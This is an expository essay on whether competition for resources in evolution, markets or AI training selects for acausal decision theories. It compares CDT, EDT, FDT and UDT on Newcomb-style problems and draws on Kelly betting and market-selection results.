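# Does competition for resources select for acausal decision theories?

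## The decision theories and what it means to select among them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the standard version in academic work, an agent considers only what each act would cause. Acausal decision theories also give weight to outcomes that the act does not cause but is evidence for, or that follow from it logically. For example, an exact copy of the agent in another room must choose the same way. The theories usually recommend the same act. The exceptions are Newcomblike problems, where a non-causal link between choice and outcome is strong enough to change the answer, and in many of these the acausal reasoner ends up with more money.

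Defenders of acausal theories have emphasized this. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argued that agents who choose a whole plan before seeing the evidence "outperform" agents who choose in light of what they have seen, wherever the two methods give different answers. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed a theory of that name (FDT) and wrote that its followers "get more of what they want out of life". All three authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2017), a blog announcement of a companion article, made the strongest version of the claim, that FDT "outperforms all earlier theories in utility gained" in every problem the article considers.

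In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) argues that no one has shown that evolution, markets or the training of AI systems would tend to produce acausal agents. DiGiovanni grants that an acausal agent maximises expected utility by the standard of its own theory, but holds that this does not imply acquiring more resources than its rivals. DiGiovanni is not a partisan of CDT, and was reluctant to accept this conclusion until persuaded by two colleagues.

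### Expected utility, computed four ways

All of these theories start from expected utility. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an act is the average of those numbers, weighted by each outcome's probability if the agent performs the act.

That last condition matters, as a student in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows. The student reasons that if a pass is coming, studying is wasted effort, and if a fail is coming, studying is wasted effort too, so there is no point in opening a book. The mistake is to forget that studying makes a pass more likely. A textbook chapter, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, puts numbers on a similar student, who expects to pass with probability 0.9 after studying and 0.2 otherwise. Say that passing after study is worth 1, failing after study −8, an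 idle pass 5 and an idle fail −2. Then studying comes to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and idling to 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. In general:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* if *a*) × U(*o*)

Here *a* is an act, the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, and U(*o*) is the utility of each. Everyone in this debate accepts the formula, but they disagree about what "if" means.

In evidential decision theory (EDT), "if" means ordinary conditional probability. The agent supposes that it has learned that it does *a*, and asks how likely each outcome then looks:

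EDT: EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), where P(*o* | *a*) = P(*o* and *a*) / P(*a*)

A CDT agent wants to know what the act would change. One common way to write this borrows the "do" operator of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The agent imagines setting its act to *a* by hand, works out everything causally downstream, and leaves the rest of the world as it was:

CDT: EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | do(*a*)) × U(*o*)

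The philosopher David Lewis had an older version of CDT, which gives the same advice in ordinary cases. The agent lists the hypotheses *K* about how the things it cares about depend causally on its acts. For each act *a*, it computes Σ P(*K*) × U(*K* and *a*), using the same probabilities P(*K*) for every act. In both EDT and CDT, the agent first conditions on anything it has already observed.

FDT keeps the surgery of CDT but performs it somewhere else. Two calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048. Neither causes the other to do so, yet it makes little sense to imagine one working calculator giving a different answer while the other stays put. Yudkowsky and Soares treat an agent's decision in the same way, as the output of a fixed function that a copy may also run and a predictor may also model. The FDT agent asks what would happen if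 that function, given its present observations *x*, returned *a*:

FDT: EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | do(FDT(*x*) = *a*)) × U(*o*)

So when an FDT agent imagines choosing differently, it also imagines its copies choosing differently and its predictors predicting differently. Unlike an EDT agent, it does not treat every correlation this way. Suppose that a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. A standard EDT agent abstains, since smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, because the presence of the lesion, unlike a predictor's forecast, does not depend on how the agent reasons.

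Updateless decision theory (UDT) goes back to a 2009 post by Wei Dai, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. A UDT agent chooses a policy, meaning a complete mapping from possible observations to acts, and judges it by the beliefs it held before observing anything. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes it as follows:

UDT: EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*)

In this formula *f* is a policy, *E* is a possible history, and M(*f*, *E*) is the probability of that history if the agent's algorithm implements *f*. The agent finds the best policy once and, when an observation arrives, does what that policy prescribes. Soares and Fallenstein point out that this combines two separate ideas, choosing policies instead of single acts and recognizing that identical algorithms give identical outputs. FDT and UDT both belong to the family of logical decision theories (LDT). Yudkowsky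 and Soares prefer a version of FDT that also chooses among policies, so it agrees with UDT on the four problems that follow.

### Four problems

The physicist William Newcomb devised the first of these problems, **Newcomb's problem**, in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both (two-boxing). A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted one-boxing.

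A CDT agent notes that the contents are settled. Whatever the probability that the million is there, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, so it two-boxes. A friend who could see into the opaque box would give the same advice in either case, as the textbook chapter observes. An EDT agent calculates 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for one box, against 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 for two. It takes one. So do FDT and UDT agents, who reach the same figures by supposing that their decision function returns one answer or the other. The predictor need not be anywhere near this good. With these sums, one-boxing has the higher conditional expectation as soon as accuracy passes 50.05%. (Some philosophers have refined EDT with an extra step of self-examination that leads it to two-box; "EDT" means the plain version.)

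In **the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy**, two identical agents in separate rooms each choose to cooperate or defect, with no predictor involved. Each gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. A CDT agent holds fixed the probability *p* that its copy cooperates, so it values cooperating at 1 + 6*p* and defecting at 4 + 6*p*. It therefore defects, as does its copy, and both get 4. An EDT agent treats its own cooperation as conclusive evidence that its copy cooperates, while an FDT or UDT agent treats the two choices as one output. In both cases, the agent and its copy cooperate and get 7 each. If the other player is only similar and matches the agent's choice with probability *q*, cooperating is worth 1 + 6*q* and defecting is worth 10 − 6*q*, so cooperating is better only when *q* exceeds three quarters, a higher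 threshold than in Newcomb's problem.

In **Parfit's hitchhiker**, a hitchhiker is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift into town in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the deal but can tell with 99% accuracy whether the hitchhiker would pay. The hitchhiker values survival at $1,000,000. Once in town, a CDT agent would not pay, because it would gain nothing by paying. An EDT agent would not pay either, because it would already know it was safe, and paying would only be evidence that it would have less money. The driver usually predicts this and leaves both agents behind. An FDT or UDT agent would pay, so it usually gets the lift.

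Vladimir Nesov posed the last problem, **counterfactual mugging**, in a 2009 post of the same name on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this theory developed. A perfect predictor called Omega flips a coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, provided that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The agent learns of the game only after the coin has come up tails. CDT and EDT agents refuse, because paying now would neither cause them to receive the $10,000 nor be evidence that they will. A UDT agent pays, because before the flip a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. An FDT agent choosing between policies pays for the same reason.

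The table gives each agent's choice and its average result, with predictions that are 99% accurate in Newcomb's problem and the hitchhiker case. For Omega's coin flip, the result is the average over both sides of the coin.

| Problem | CDT agent | EDT agent | FDT or UDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes, $11,000 | one box, $990,000 | one box, $990,000 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy | defects, 4 | cooperates, 7 | cooperates, 7 |
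| Parfit's hitchhiker | does not pay, −$990,000 | does not pay, −$990,000 | pays, −$10,990 |
| Counterfactual mugging | refuses, $0 | refuses, $0 | pays, $4,950 |

Acausal agents therefore do not all choose alike. EDT agents choose as FDT agents do in the first two problems and as CDT agents do in the other two, where the agent has already seen something that an agent choosing a policy disregards. Only FDT and UDT agents pay in those last two problems, but the problems are less alike than the table suggests. The hitchhiker who pays has already received the lift, whereas the agent who pays Omega loses $100 and will get nothing for it. Nesov rules out any later meeting with Omega, and asks whether giving up money for a purely counterfactual benefit is "an example of winning".

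### What selection requires

Selection occurs when an inherited type's share of a population grows because its members gain resources or reproduce faster than others. It requires variation, inheritance and different rates of growth. An argument that competition selects for acausal decision theories has to establish all three.

Selection can favor one decision theory over another only if agents who follow them behave differently. A CDT agent and an FDT agent who never meet a copy or a predictor will behave alike, so selection can't favor either one, whatever theory each claims to follow. The same holds in Parfit's hitchhiker if the CDT agent has signed a binding contract to pay the driver, because both agents will then pay.

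Offspring, successor firms, or the next version of a program would inherit a decision procedure, which includes a way of modelling problems and a stock of shortcuts as well as any theory the agent consults. DiGiovanni stresses that two agents can share a theory as their ideal and still differ in the rest of their procedures. It is also unclear whether an agent could pass on FDT or UDT in full. Yudkowsky and Soares described working out which things depend logically on a decision as perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) cautions that UDT only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee every situation. A rougher disposition, such as a habit of one-boxing or of paying drivers, could more plausibly spread.

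The trait also has to affect growth. The relevant payoffs are material resources, meaning money, energy, offspring, computing power, or anything else that lets a type of agent persist and multiply. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that the dollars in their examples represent subjective utility, but for selection they have to be real dollars that the winner can turn into more agents of the same type.

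### Rational, desirable, or widespread

People who argue about whether acausal agents "win" may be arguing about which theory is rational, which theory an agent would wish to have, or which theory spreads, and these questions can have different answers.

Defenders of CDT accept that one-boxers are richer but deny that this shows good judgement. The textbook chapter remarks that people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but nobody should buy a business-class ticket in order to become rich. On this view, the predictor gave the one-boxers better options, and they then passed up $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to what the agent will choose, which is up to the agent. *On Functional Decision Theory*, an essay whose author favours two-boxing, traces the dispute to Yudkowsky and Soares's view that a pattern of behaviour should be judged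 by how good it is for the agent.

The two sides disagree less about which theory we should want an agent to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a position on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box even though one-boxing itself is irrational. Similarly, according to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, CDT and EDT agents who refuse Omega's request would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares think it strange to call one theory correct while hoping that one's daughter follows another, but a causal decision theorist can accept that strangeness.

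Neither answer settles which theory spreads. Someone can think one-boxing is rational, and wish they were a one-boxer, without expecting one-boxers to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent who always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet, and a predictor who rewards only agents who follow that rule. They reasonably set such cases aside as unfair, since they are comparing theories to find a good way of making decisions, and they accept that no theory can do best in every setting. But if such predictors were common and paid in real money, alphabetical choosers would multiply, however foolish their rule. DiGiovanni's challenge is only about which theory spreads, as is the question of whether competition for resources favours acausal agents.

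## Why maximising expected utility does not imply being selected

Agents who follow different decision theories can all maximise expected utility, because each theory computes it differently. In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent calculates that taking one box has the higher expected utility. A CDT agent that thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty values taking one box at $500,000 and taking both at $501,000, so it takes both.

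DiGiovanni's argument builds on this. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. A decision theory includes a definition of expected utility, and these definitions differ.
2. An agent that follows a theory faithfully maximises expected utility as that theory defines it.
3. "Maximises expected utility" is therefore true of faithful CDT agents and faithful FDT agents alike, so it cannot rank them.
4. Selection ranks agents by how many material resources they gather and how fast they multiply.
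5. How much an agent gathers depends on the situations it meets, which no definition of expected utility can settle.
6. So anyone who says that competition favours acausal agents needs a further premise. It could be that one-boxers tend to acquire more resources. Or it could be that competition favours general intelligence, and that generally intelligent reasoners come to endorse one-boxing.

DiGiovanni has seen no convincing case for either premise. Two-boxers who expect Newcomblike problems can commit in advance to taking one box, which would cancel the one-boxers' advantage. DiGiovanni also knows of no neutral measure by which a capable reasoner would have to prefer one-boxing.

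Both sides should accept the first three steps. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) argue that EDT is mistaken, but they grant that any sensible theory is optimal by its own sense of optimality. Scoring badly by the other theory's formula therefore doesn't in itself mean that an agent has made a mistake. They conclude that the way to attack a sensible theory is to make its sense of optimality look foolish.

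Still, the premise about resources looks easy to supply. One-boxers have a million dollars.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have made this point for decades, usually by taunting two-boxers with "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Lewis gave the two-boxers' answer in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). They never had a choice about whether to have a million, because the money was already missing when they chose and "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Lewis preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since "rewards" might suggest that taking one box brings the money about. Greene, in *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), thinks two-boxers should stop talking about rewards for irrationality, because the predictor responds to predicted one-boxing whether or not it is rational. On his view, two-boxers should accept that rational agents end up worse off here.

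Lewis wanted to show that, whatever rationality turns out to be, a good enough predictor could arrange for irrational people to be rich and rational people to be poor. He did not claim to have won the argument, because he found that a one-boxer could consistently deny that claim.

In his argument, the predictor announces that from now on it will leave a million for anyone it expects to choose irrationally by EDT's standard. Suppose that taking one box is irrational. Then the agent knows that the million is left for those who take one box, so EDT recommends taking one box. Suppose instead that taking both boxes is irrational. Then the million is left for those who take both, so EDT recommends taking both. If EDT is indifferent, neither choice is irrational and the predictor never leaves a million, so taking both is better by $1,000 and EDT is not indifferent. Each supposition leads to a contradiction,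 so there can be no such predictor. An EDT agent can never expect, at the moment of choice, that the act it considers irrational is the one associated with riches, whereas a CDT agent can, and does in Newcomb's problem.

Lewis therefore called the matter a standoff. *Richness and rationality* (2018), a later paper on the taunt, also finds deadlock.

He allowed an exception for cases where the riches come as a surprise. This hardly matters to a theory of rational choice, since nobody blames an agent for what it could not foresee, but it matters a good deal for selection, which depends on what agents actually receive. Suppose an EDT agent believes that the predictor is 99% accurate, but the predictor actually tosses a coin. The agent takes one box and averages $500,000, while a two-boxer averages $501,000. The EDT agent has maximised expected utility by its own standard, yet it will keep averaging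 $1,000 less per game until it corrects its belief or its lineage dies out.

### Average payoffs, and payoffs with the contents fixed

Say that the predictor is right with probability *p*, whichever choice the agent makes. A one-boxer finds the million when the predictor is right. A two-boxer finds it when the predictor is wrong, and has the extra $1,000 either way. On average, then:

One-boxers get 1,000,000*p*

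Two-boxers get 1,000,000(1 − *p*) + 1,000

The two are equal when 2,000,000*p* = 1,001,000, or *p* = 0.5005.

| Predictor's accuracy | One-boxers' average | Two-boxers' average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The threshold is this low because the large prize is a thousand times the small one. With a small prize *s* and a large prize *L*, the threshold is 1/2 + *s*/(2*L*), so putting $500,000 in the transparent box would raise it to 75%.

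High overall accuracy does not guarantee that one-boxers earn more, though. Suppose 99% of people are one-boxers and the predictor always fills the opaque box. It is right 99% of the time, yet two-boxers leave with $1,001,000 and one-boxers with $1,000,000. One-boxers earn more on average only if the box is full more often for them than for two-boxers, by more than one case in a thousand. In Lewis's proof, likewise, EDT recommends one-boxing only if the million is more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing by more than 0.001.

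Holding the contents of the opaque box fixed gives the opposite ranking, since two-boxing then gains $1,000 however accurate the predictor is.

Both comparisons are correct. If 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers face a predictor that is right 99% of the time, about 990 of the one-boxers and 10 of the two-boxers get a full box. Among people with full boxes, each two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than each one-boxer, and the same is true among people with empty boxes. But because nearly all the full boxes go to one-boxers, the one-boxers leave with about $990 million in total and the two-boxers with about $11 million. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

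Isaacs and Levinstein have the causal decision theorist reply that one-boxers' tendency to "walk into better rooms" is irrelevant to who chose well. This may be right about rationality, but it fails as a reply about selection, because an agent that keeps walking into better rooms has more resources for producing successors. If each type multiplied in proportion to its winnings, one-boxers would go from half of this population to about 99% of it in one round.

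In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a fictional two-boxer conclude that the sign of rationality is creating wealth in the long run, rather than having it. This suits two-boxers well, since taking the second box adds $1,000 to whatever the agent was going to get. But money pays for offspring or computing power equally well whether or not the agent created it.

### The choice of yardstick

Ranking theories by average payoff requires choosing a measure of performance, and critics of the "winning" argument say that this choice begs the question. Caspar Oesterheld, who works on decision theory, has suggested that settling on a measure is probably just as hard as settling on a theory, because plausible measures and plausible theories match up so easily. Average payoff given the act matches EDT, payoff with the contents held fixed matches CDT, and the payoff of a whole plan, judged before any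 evidence comes in, matches UDT.

DiGiovanni makes this criticism of Hintze, who argued in 2014 that UDT succeeds more than other theories. Hintze measured success by expected utility *ex ante*, before the agent learns how things have turned out. UDT is by definition the theory that maximises this, so it was guaranteed to do best by that measure. In the counterfactual mugging, an agent who pays Omega is $4,950 better off ex ante, but $100 worse off *ex post*, once the coin has landed tails.

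"Ex ante" expected utility depends on the time at which it is calculated. Greene discusses a rule from the philosopher David Gauthier, under which an agent should carry out the plan that would have maximised its expected utility at some earlier time. In Newcomb's problem, the rule recommends taking one box if that time is before the prediction and two boxes if it is after.

The ex ante figure does, however, match the average amount agents actually receive if Omega tosses a separate coin for each member of a large population. About half of the payers then receive $10,000 and the rest lose $100, so payers average about $4,950, while refusers average nothing. If Omega instead tosses one coin for everybody and it lands tails, every payer loses $100 and no payer wins anything to offset the losses. DiGiovanni is right that Hintze's definition of success cannot show that UDT agents will flourish.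 With separate coins, though, their higher average follows from simple arithmetic, and a follower of CDT would calculate the same total.

*Decision Theory Anti-realism*, a blog essay, lists eight things people might mean when they call one decision theory better than another. One is about which choice would leave an agent better off if a miracle overrode its programming at the last moment. The answer is two boxes, since the predictor did not foresee the miracle. Another is about whether the actual agents who take one box do better than the actual agents who take two. They do, and the essay remarks that this is essentially the definition of EDT. Other items concern how to program an agent, or which theory its programmers should believe. The essay concludes that there is probably no fact about which theory is best, any more than there is about the best programming language. It adds that people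 will have nothing left to debate once they specify precisely enough what they want from a theory.

One precise claim about selection is that, in a stated environment, agents built to take one box will gather more resources and leave more successors than agents built to take two. This claim could be false, but it does not presuppose EDT or UDT.

People also use "winning" more loosely. Sometimes they mean never taking a series of actions that is certain to leave one worse off. This excludes very little, since agents with quite different beliefs and methods can all avoid such actions. Sometimes they mean using methods that have worked so far, which is sound advice only if the conditions that made those methods work still hold. This second sense does roughly describe selection, because the types that are common today are the ones that did well under past conditions, whether or not those conditions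 last.

### Decision theories as treatments in an experiment

Greene comes closer than most philosophers to making the comparison relevant to selection. Greene likens a decision theorist to a pharmacologist testing a drug, except that the trials are thought experiments. The theorist has to decide what to vary. If the experiment varies the act, it must control for everything the act does not cause, including the prediction, and two-boxing earns $1,000 more. If the experiment varies the theory, it starts when the agents adopt their theories, before the predictor examines them, and agents whose theory recommends one-boxing usually get $1 million.

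Both experiments measure ordinary cause and effect, so on Greene's account someone can favour one-boxing without accepting EDT's way of computing expected utility. The dispute is over which experiment we should use to judge what is rational, and Greene favours the one that varies the theory. On this view, it would be odd if rationality held people back the way false beliefs or bad luck do.

*coherent care*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues against the compromise view that CDT is right about acts while one-boxing is right as a policy. We don't need to decide whether that view is right to work out what selection favours, because selection multiplies types of agent rather than single acts.

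EDT fares less well in Greene's experiments than its success in Newcomb's problem suggests. In a transparent version of the problem, the agent sees what is in both boxes before choosing. An accurate predictor foresees that CDT and EDT agents would both take the extra $1,000, so both types usually find no million. In the smoking lesion case, an EDT agent that abstains gives up a pleasure and gets no protection from cancer. A survey would still show less cancer among abstainers than among smokers, so anyone who used it to measure how abstaining types fare would wrongly conclude that abstaining protects against cancer.

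However, Greene wants a theory of rational choice, and so assumes that agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to think, which would not be true in a competition for resources. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Greene also sets aside problems that reward or punish agents for the theory they follow, such as a demon that kills everyone who follows CDT. Such a demon would still affect selection, because no CDT agents would survive.

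Greene also sketches a version for imperfect agents. It fixes a set of problems, a level of cognitive ability and a time limit, and compares the theories by their weighted average success. This is closer to what selection favours, if the weights match how often the problems occur. Under this measure, a theory that needs an hour of calculation to find the best act may lose to a crude habit that finds it immediately.

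The difference is clearest when the predictor fills the box before the agent exists, because the agent's adoption of a theory then cannot have caused the money to be there. Greene says that an experiment on such a case might measure the merits of an "agent generator", but not the agent's own rationality. But selection depends on agent generators, such as family lines and companies that train AI systems, which produce agents of a certain type. If a predictor inspects a family line and leaves money for descendants it expects to one-box, the line can afford more descendants, even though none of them caused the money to be there.

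### The environment has to come first

Greene suspects that no theory does best in every appropriate case. If so, a claim about selection has to say which cases occur. Let *f*(*s*) be the share of an agent's encounters that are of kind *s*, and let π(*t*, *s*) be the average amount that agents of type *t* take away from such an encounter. The average takings of type *t* per encounter are then:

Σ *f*(*s*) × π(*t*, *s*)

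Once the environment and the types are fixed, causal and evidential decision theorists can compute this and agree on the result, whatever they think of the agents' choices. The claim that competition favours acausal agents could therefore still be true despite the objection about yardsticks, which only blocks the inference from "maximises expected utility" to "will spread". Anyone who still wants to conclude that an agent will spread has to say what *f* is.

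Which agents gather more depends heavily on *f*. A world might contain only two kinds of encounter: Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, and a request for $100 from Omega after a coin has landed tails for everybody. On average, an FDT agent that chooses among policies gains $979,000 more than a CDT agent from each Newcomb problem, and loses $100 to each request, which the CDT agent refuses. CDT agents gather more if there are over 9,790 requests for every Newcomb problem. EDT agents one-box and refuse the requests, so they do at least as well as CDT or FDT agents in every such mixture. FDT agents overtake EDT agents if the world also contains enough Newcomb problems with transparent boxes.

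The average also has to be per agent. A case from Isaacs and Levinstein shows how averaging over another unit can mislead. Captors toss a coin and will torture their prisoner, John, if it lands tails. John then sees two lights, with his memory erased in between. Each light is red with probability 90% after tails and 10% after heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure any later light is red too, and he knows he will decide the same way each time. Under EDT, he should pay. Payers see extra red lights that carry no information, so a red light is weaker evidence of torture for a payer than for a refuser. In the version that Isaacs and Levinstein calculate in full, the probability of torture given a red light is about 0.87 for a payer and 0.9 for a refuser.

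But payers are tortured exactly as often as refusers, and they lose an average of $1.09 each. (Half of the time they see red first and pay twice, and in the 9% of cases where green comes before red they pay once.) Payers seem to do better if we count cases of torture per red light instead of per prisoner. Isaacs and Levinstein take this to show that "why ain'cha rich?" counts against EDT as well as for it.

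In the comments beneath the original essay, DiGiovanni suggests that environments tend to reward being the sort of agent that others want to treat well once they have observed it, but not acting in ways that would have earned such treatment had others been able to observe the agent. A one-boxer whom the predictor has examined benefits from a disposition that the predictor observed. A CDT agent can benefit in the same way if it commits to one-boxing before the predictor looks.

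## What evolutionary and market selection reward

A type's average takings do not settle whether it will spread, because resources compound. What an agent wins in one round changes how much it can invest, or how many offspring it can feed, in the next. The standard model of how a population's make-up changes is the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker published in 1978. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) has a version for separate generations:

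*p*ᵢ′ = *p*ᵢ × *W*ᵢ / *W̄*

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the population that belongs to type *i* now, and *p*ᵢ′ is its share in the next generation. *W*ᵢ is the type's fitness, the average number of successors that each member leaves. *W̄* is the average fitness of the whole population, which is the sum of *p*ᵢ × *W*ᵢ over all types. If shares change only slightly from one generation to the next, we can treat the change as continuous:

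d*p*ᵢ/d*t* = *p*ᵢ × (*W*ᵢ − *W̄*) / *W̄*

The left-hand side is the rate at which the type's share changes at time *t*. The share rises if the type is fitter than average and falls if it is less fit.

Suppose two types start out equally common, and each member of one leaves three successors while each member of the other leaves two. Average fitness is initially 2.5, so the fitter type's share rises from 50% to 0.5 × 3 / 2.5 = 60% after one generation, and to about 69% after two. The ratio of the fitter type to the other grows by half each generation.

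A type spreads when its fitness is higher than the population's average. If strangers meet at random to play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, defectors always do better than average while any cooperators remain, so they take over even though everyone ends up worse off than if all had cooperated. This can change if meetings are not random. Fitness also multiplies over time, so a type that leaves three successors per member in one generation and none in the next is extinct, although it averaged 1.5. Fitness depends on how many successors a type leaves, regardless of what its members expected or why they acted as they did.

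### A favourable bet

Maximizing expected utility can differ from maximizing growth even where every decision theory recommends the same choice. For example, suppose a bettor can repeatedly stake any fraction of its money, at even odds, on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Nobody is predicting the bettor, and the coin does not depend on the bettor's reasoning, so CDT, EDT, FDT and UDT agents with the same utility function all bet the same amount on heads.

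A bettor that maximises expected money stakes everything each round, because each dollar staked returns $1.20 on average. After 20 rounds its expected wealth is 1.2²⁰, or about 38 times its starting wealth. But it has any money left only if it wins every round, which has a probability of 0.6²⁰, or about 0.00004. The expectation is high only because the one bettor in about 27,000 that wins every round ends with over a million times its starting wealth.

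Now say that the bettor stakes a fixed fraction *a* of its wealth. A win multiplies its wealth by 1 + *a* and a loss by 1 − *a*, so its average growth rate per round is:

*g*(*a*) = 0.6 × ln(1 + *a*) + 0.4 × ln(1 − *a*)

The growth rate *g* is highest when 0.6/(1 + *a*) = 0.4/(1 − *a*), which gives *a* = 0.2. The Kelly rule, named after John Kelly of Bell Labs, is to stake the fraction that maximises growth. With a 20% stake, *g* is 0.0201, or about 2% a round. A typical run of 20 rounds, with 12 wins and 8 losses, leaves the bettor with about 1.5 times its starting money.

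Staking too much can be as bad as not playing. For a probability of winning slightly above one half, 0.5 + δ, *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) approximates the growth rate from staking a fraction *a* of one's money as 2*a*δ − *a*²/2. This rate peaks at *a* = 2δ and falls to zero at *a* = 4δ. So a bettor who stakes 40% on our coin, where δ = 0.1, has a growth rate of roughly zero, even though its expected money rises by 8% a round.

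People find this surprisingly hard. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 people, mostly finance students and young professionals, $25 each and half an hour to bet on such a coin, with winnings capped at $250. Eighteen of them staked everything on one flip at some point, and 28% went bust. Haghani and Dewey also calculated that a Kelly bettor would make a mean of about $3.2 million from 300 flips with no cap, but a median of only $10,504, so expected money is a poor guide to the likely outcome even for a sensible bettor.

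The Kelly bettor also maximises expected utility if its utility is the logarithm of its wealth. The two bettors differ in how much they value each extra dollar, and either could follow any of the four decision theories. An agent could have the right theory for dealing with predictors and still lose all its money on other bets before it meets one.

If a million all-in bettors each bet on a separate coin, about 37 would still have money after 20 rounds, and together they would hold about 38 times what the million began with. A million Kelly bettors would hold only 2.2 times their starting total. By round 50, though, almost certainly none of the all-in bettors would have any money left.

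Economists have argued over a similar case. In 1991, DeLong and three co-authors suggested that overconfident traders could survive as a group because a lucky few would get rich fast enough to make up for the rest. In their survey *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), Blume and Easley reply that this result is a mathematical artifact that appears only if the number of traders goes to infinity before time does. With any fixed number of traders, if each overconfident trader's share of the wealth shrinks to zero, the group's share does too.

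### Which traders end up with the money

The idea that markets select among firms is much older. Alchian (1950) pointed out that "maximise profits" cannot guide action when profits are uncertain, since one option may have a higher mean and another a narrower spread. He argued that firms survive by making profits, whether through reasoning or luck. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, quote his comparison with a race, where the prize goes to "the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". Milton Friedman (1953) drew the bolder conclusion that economists may treat surviving firms as if they maximised profits.

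Friedman's conclusion is harder to defend when profits are random. Dutta and Radner showed in 1999 that a firm which maximises the expected value of its dividends, discounted for delay, is certain to fail eventually. Such a firm pays out everything above a certain level of reserves, and a run of losses eventually uses up those reserves. Firms that follow other rules have some chance of lasting forever. The failing firm's policy was still not a mistake, because it gave the owners the dividends they wanted.

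The results for investors are more favourable to good reasoning. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) summarises a theorem Blume and Easley proved in 1992. If all agents have the same savings rule, those who maximise the expected logarithm of next period's outcomes end up with all the wealth. If nobody does this, the agents who prosper most need not be the best forecasters.

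Later models let traders choose how much to save. Sandroni found that if some traders have correct beliefs, and all are equally patient, then only traders with correct beliefs survive. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to a wider class of economies. (Their title is the same taunt that one-boxers aim at two-boxers.)

Suppose that state A occurs with probability 0.6 each period and state B otherwise, and that traders can buy one security that pays out in A and another that pays out in B. Traders with logarithmic utility divide their investments in proportion to their beliefs. A well-informed trader puts 60 cents of each invested dollar on A and 40 cents on B, while a trader who thinks the states equally likely puts 50 cents on each. If the two save at the same rate, the informed trader's wealth relative to the other's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5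 = 1.2 whenever A occurs and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 whenever B occurs. These are the Kelly bettor's multipliers, so the informed trader gains on the other by about 2% a period.

In the survey, Blume and Easley combine beliefs and patience in a "survival index". If the states are independent from one period to the next, a trader's index is:

*s* = ln β − Σ ρₖ × ln(ρₖ / *b*ₖ)

The discount factor β is the weight the trader gives to next period's consumption relative to this period's. The sum runs over the possible states *k*, where ρₖ is the true probability of a state and *b*ₖ is the probability the trader assigns to it. The sum is zero if the trader's beliefs are correct, and larger the further they are from the truth. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses everything. If traders are equally patient, only those with the smallest sum can survive, even when nobody's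 beliefs are correct.

Patience can make up for bad beliefs. With logarithmic utility, a trader saves a fraction β of its wealth each period. If the informed trader saves 95% and the misinformed one 98%, their indices are −0.051 and −0.040, so the misinformed trader ends up with all the wealth.

Attitudes to risk do not appear in the index. This does not conflict with the fate of the all-in bettor, because the theorem does not cover that bettor. It assumes that the value of an extra dollar to a trader rises without limit as the trader's consumption approaches zero, and nobody like that stakes everything. It also assumes that the economy's total resources stay within fixed bounds. If they grow or shrink fast enough, the shape of a trader's utility function matters too.

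The other major assumption is that markets are complete, meaning that traders can bet on every possible state. If markets are incomplete, traders with correct beliefs may be unable to bet against those who are wrong. Blume and Easley construct an example with a single asset that doubles an investor's money each period. One trader knows this, while another believes the money will triple. The optimist therefore saves more and gets richer. The informed trader's share of their combined wealth falls from half in the first period to about 2.5% in the tenth. The informed trader could profit by selling a security that paid out only if the optimist were right, but this market has no such security.

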